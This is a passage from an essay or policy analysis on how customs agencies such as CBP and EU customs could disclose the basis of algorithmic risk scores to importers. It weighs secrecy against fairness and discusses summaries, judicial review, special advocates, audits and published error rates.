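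The case for keeping the general criteria secret is much weaker. The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement already lists many of them. The White House has published most of the signs that Detective Border will look for, as a warning to fraudsters. Exiger advertises that it supplies "the only purpose-built illegal transshipment detection capability used by CBP", and that importers can now buy it to find the same risks before an agency does. If the commercial version resembles CBP's, a fraudster who buys it can get a good idea of what customs will see, while a small honest firm that can't afford it gets no explanation.

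Secrecy also hurts customs, because an importer can't correct a mistake it doesn't know about. If a database has merged two firms with similar names, the innocent one may keep getting high scores, and every search that finds nothing wastes an officer's time. Secrecy can also keep a competitor's false report from being challenged. The new EU Code lets businesses and members of the public report goods that break the rules, and customs can use those reports in risk analysis. An importer that knew what a report alleged, but not who made it, could at least respond.

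This suggests separate disclosure rules for the facts about an importer and for how the model uses them. Customs could let a company check its recorded owners, addresses and past examination results without revealing how much weight the model gives each. A fraudulent company would learn little, since it already knows its own history. Customs' own estimates, such as of a factory's capacity, are more sensitive, so customs could keep them back until it detains the goods for more than a few days or proposes a penalty.

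### Compromises

A summary is the easiest way to give an importer something to answer. In *ZZ* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a man refused entry to the United Kingdom on security grounds must at least be told the essence of those grounds, even if some evidence stayed secret. The cabinet importer could answer "we doubt that this factory made these goods" but not "inconsistencies in the supply chain." A useful test is whether an honest importer could tell from the summary which document to send.

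When customs can't disclose enough in a summary, a judge can review the secret material privately and independently check whether the finding has any basis. But a judge who hears only from customs may not know facts the importer could supply, such as that cabinet factories often run two shifts. The United Kingdom uses special advocates, lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party, but they normally can't discuss it with that party afterwards. The expense makes sense for a company facing a ruinous penalty or the loss of its right to import. For a two-day hold, the hearing would come long after the goods had left.

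Independent audits deal better with errors that affect many shipments, and an auditor can examine the model without publishing anything a smuggler could use. But the Ohio company won't learn from an audit that its own record is wrong. Auditors could help individual importers more if they also took complaints, for example from firms whose shipments customs had repeatedly searched without finding anything.

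Publishing error rates is the least objectionable compromise. The White House's figures for discrepancies after release show why these rates are needed. The number of cases more than tripled, while the average assessment fell from about $102,000 to about $80,000. CBP may have been catching smaller frauds or questioning more doubtful cases, or higher tariffs may have created new kinds of mistakes. Outsiders cannot tell without knowing how many shipments CBP questioned and then cleared.

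The June order requires annual transparency reports on enforcement but doesn't require them to include error rates. CBP could use the reports to publish the results of examinations and random controls, along with how many of its findings failed on protest or in court. It would have to group the figures broadly enough not to reveal which lanes it rarely checks. A smuggler who learns that 96% of flagged containers are clean still doesn't know how to avoid a flag, but an importer's lawyer could cite the figure to a judge when customs uses a high score to justify continuing to hold the goods.
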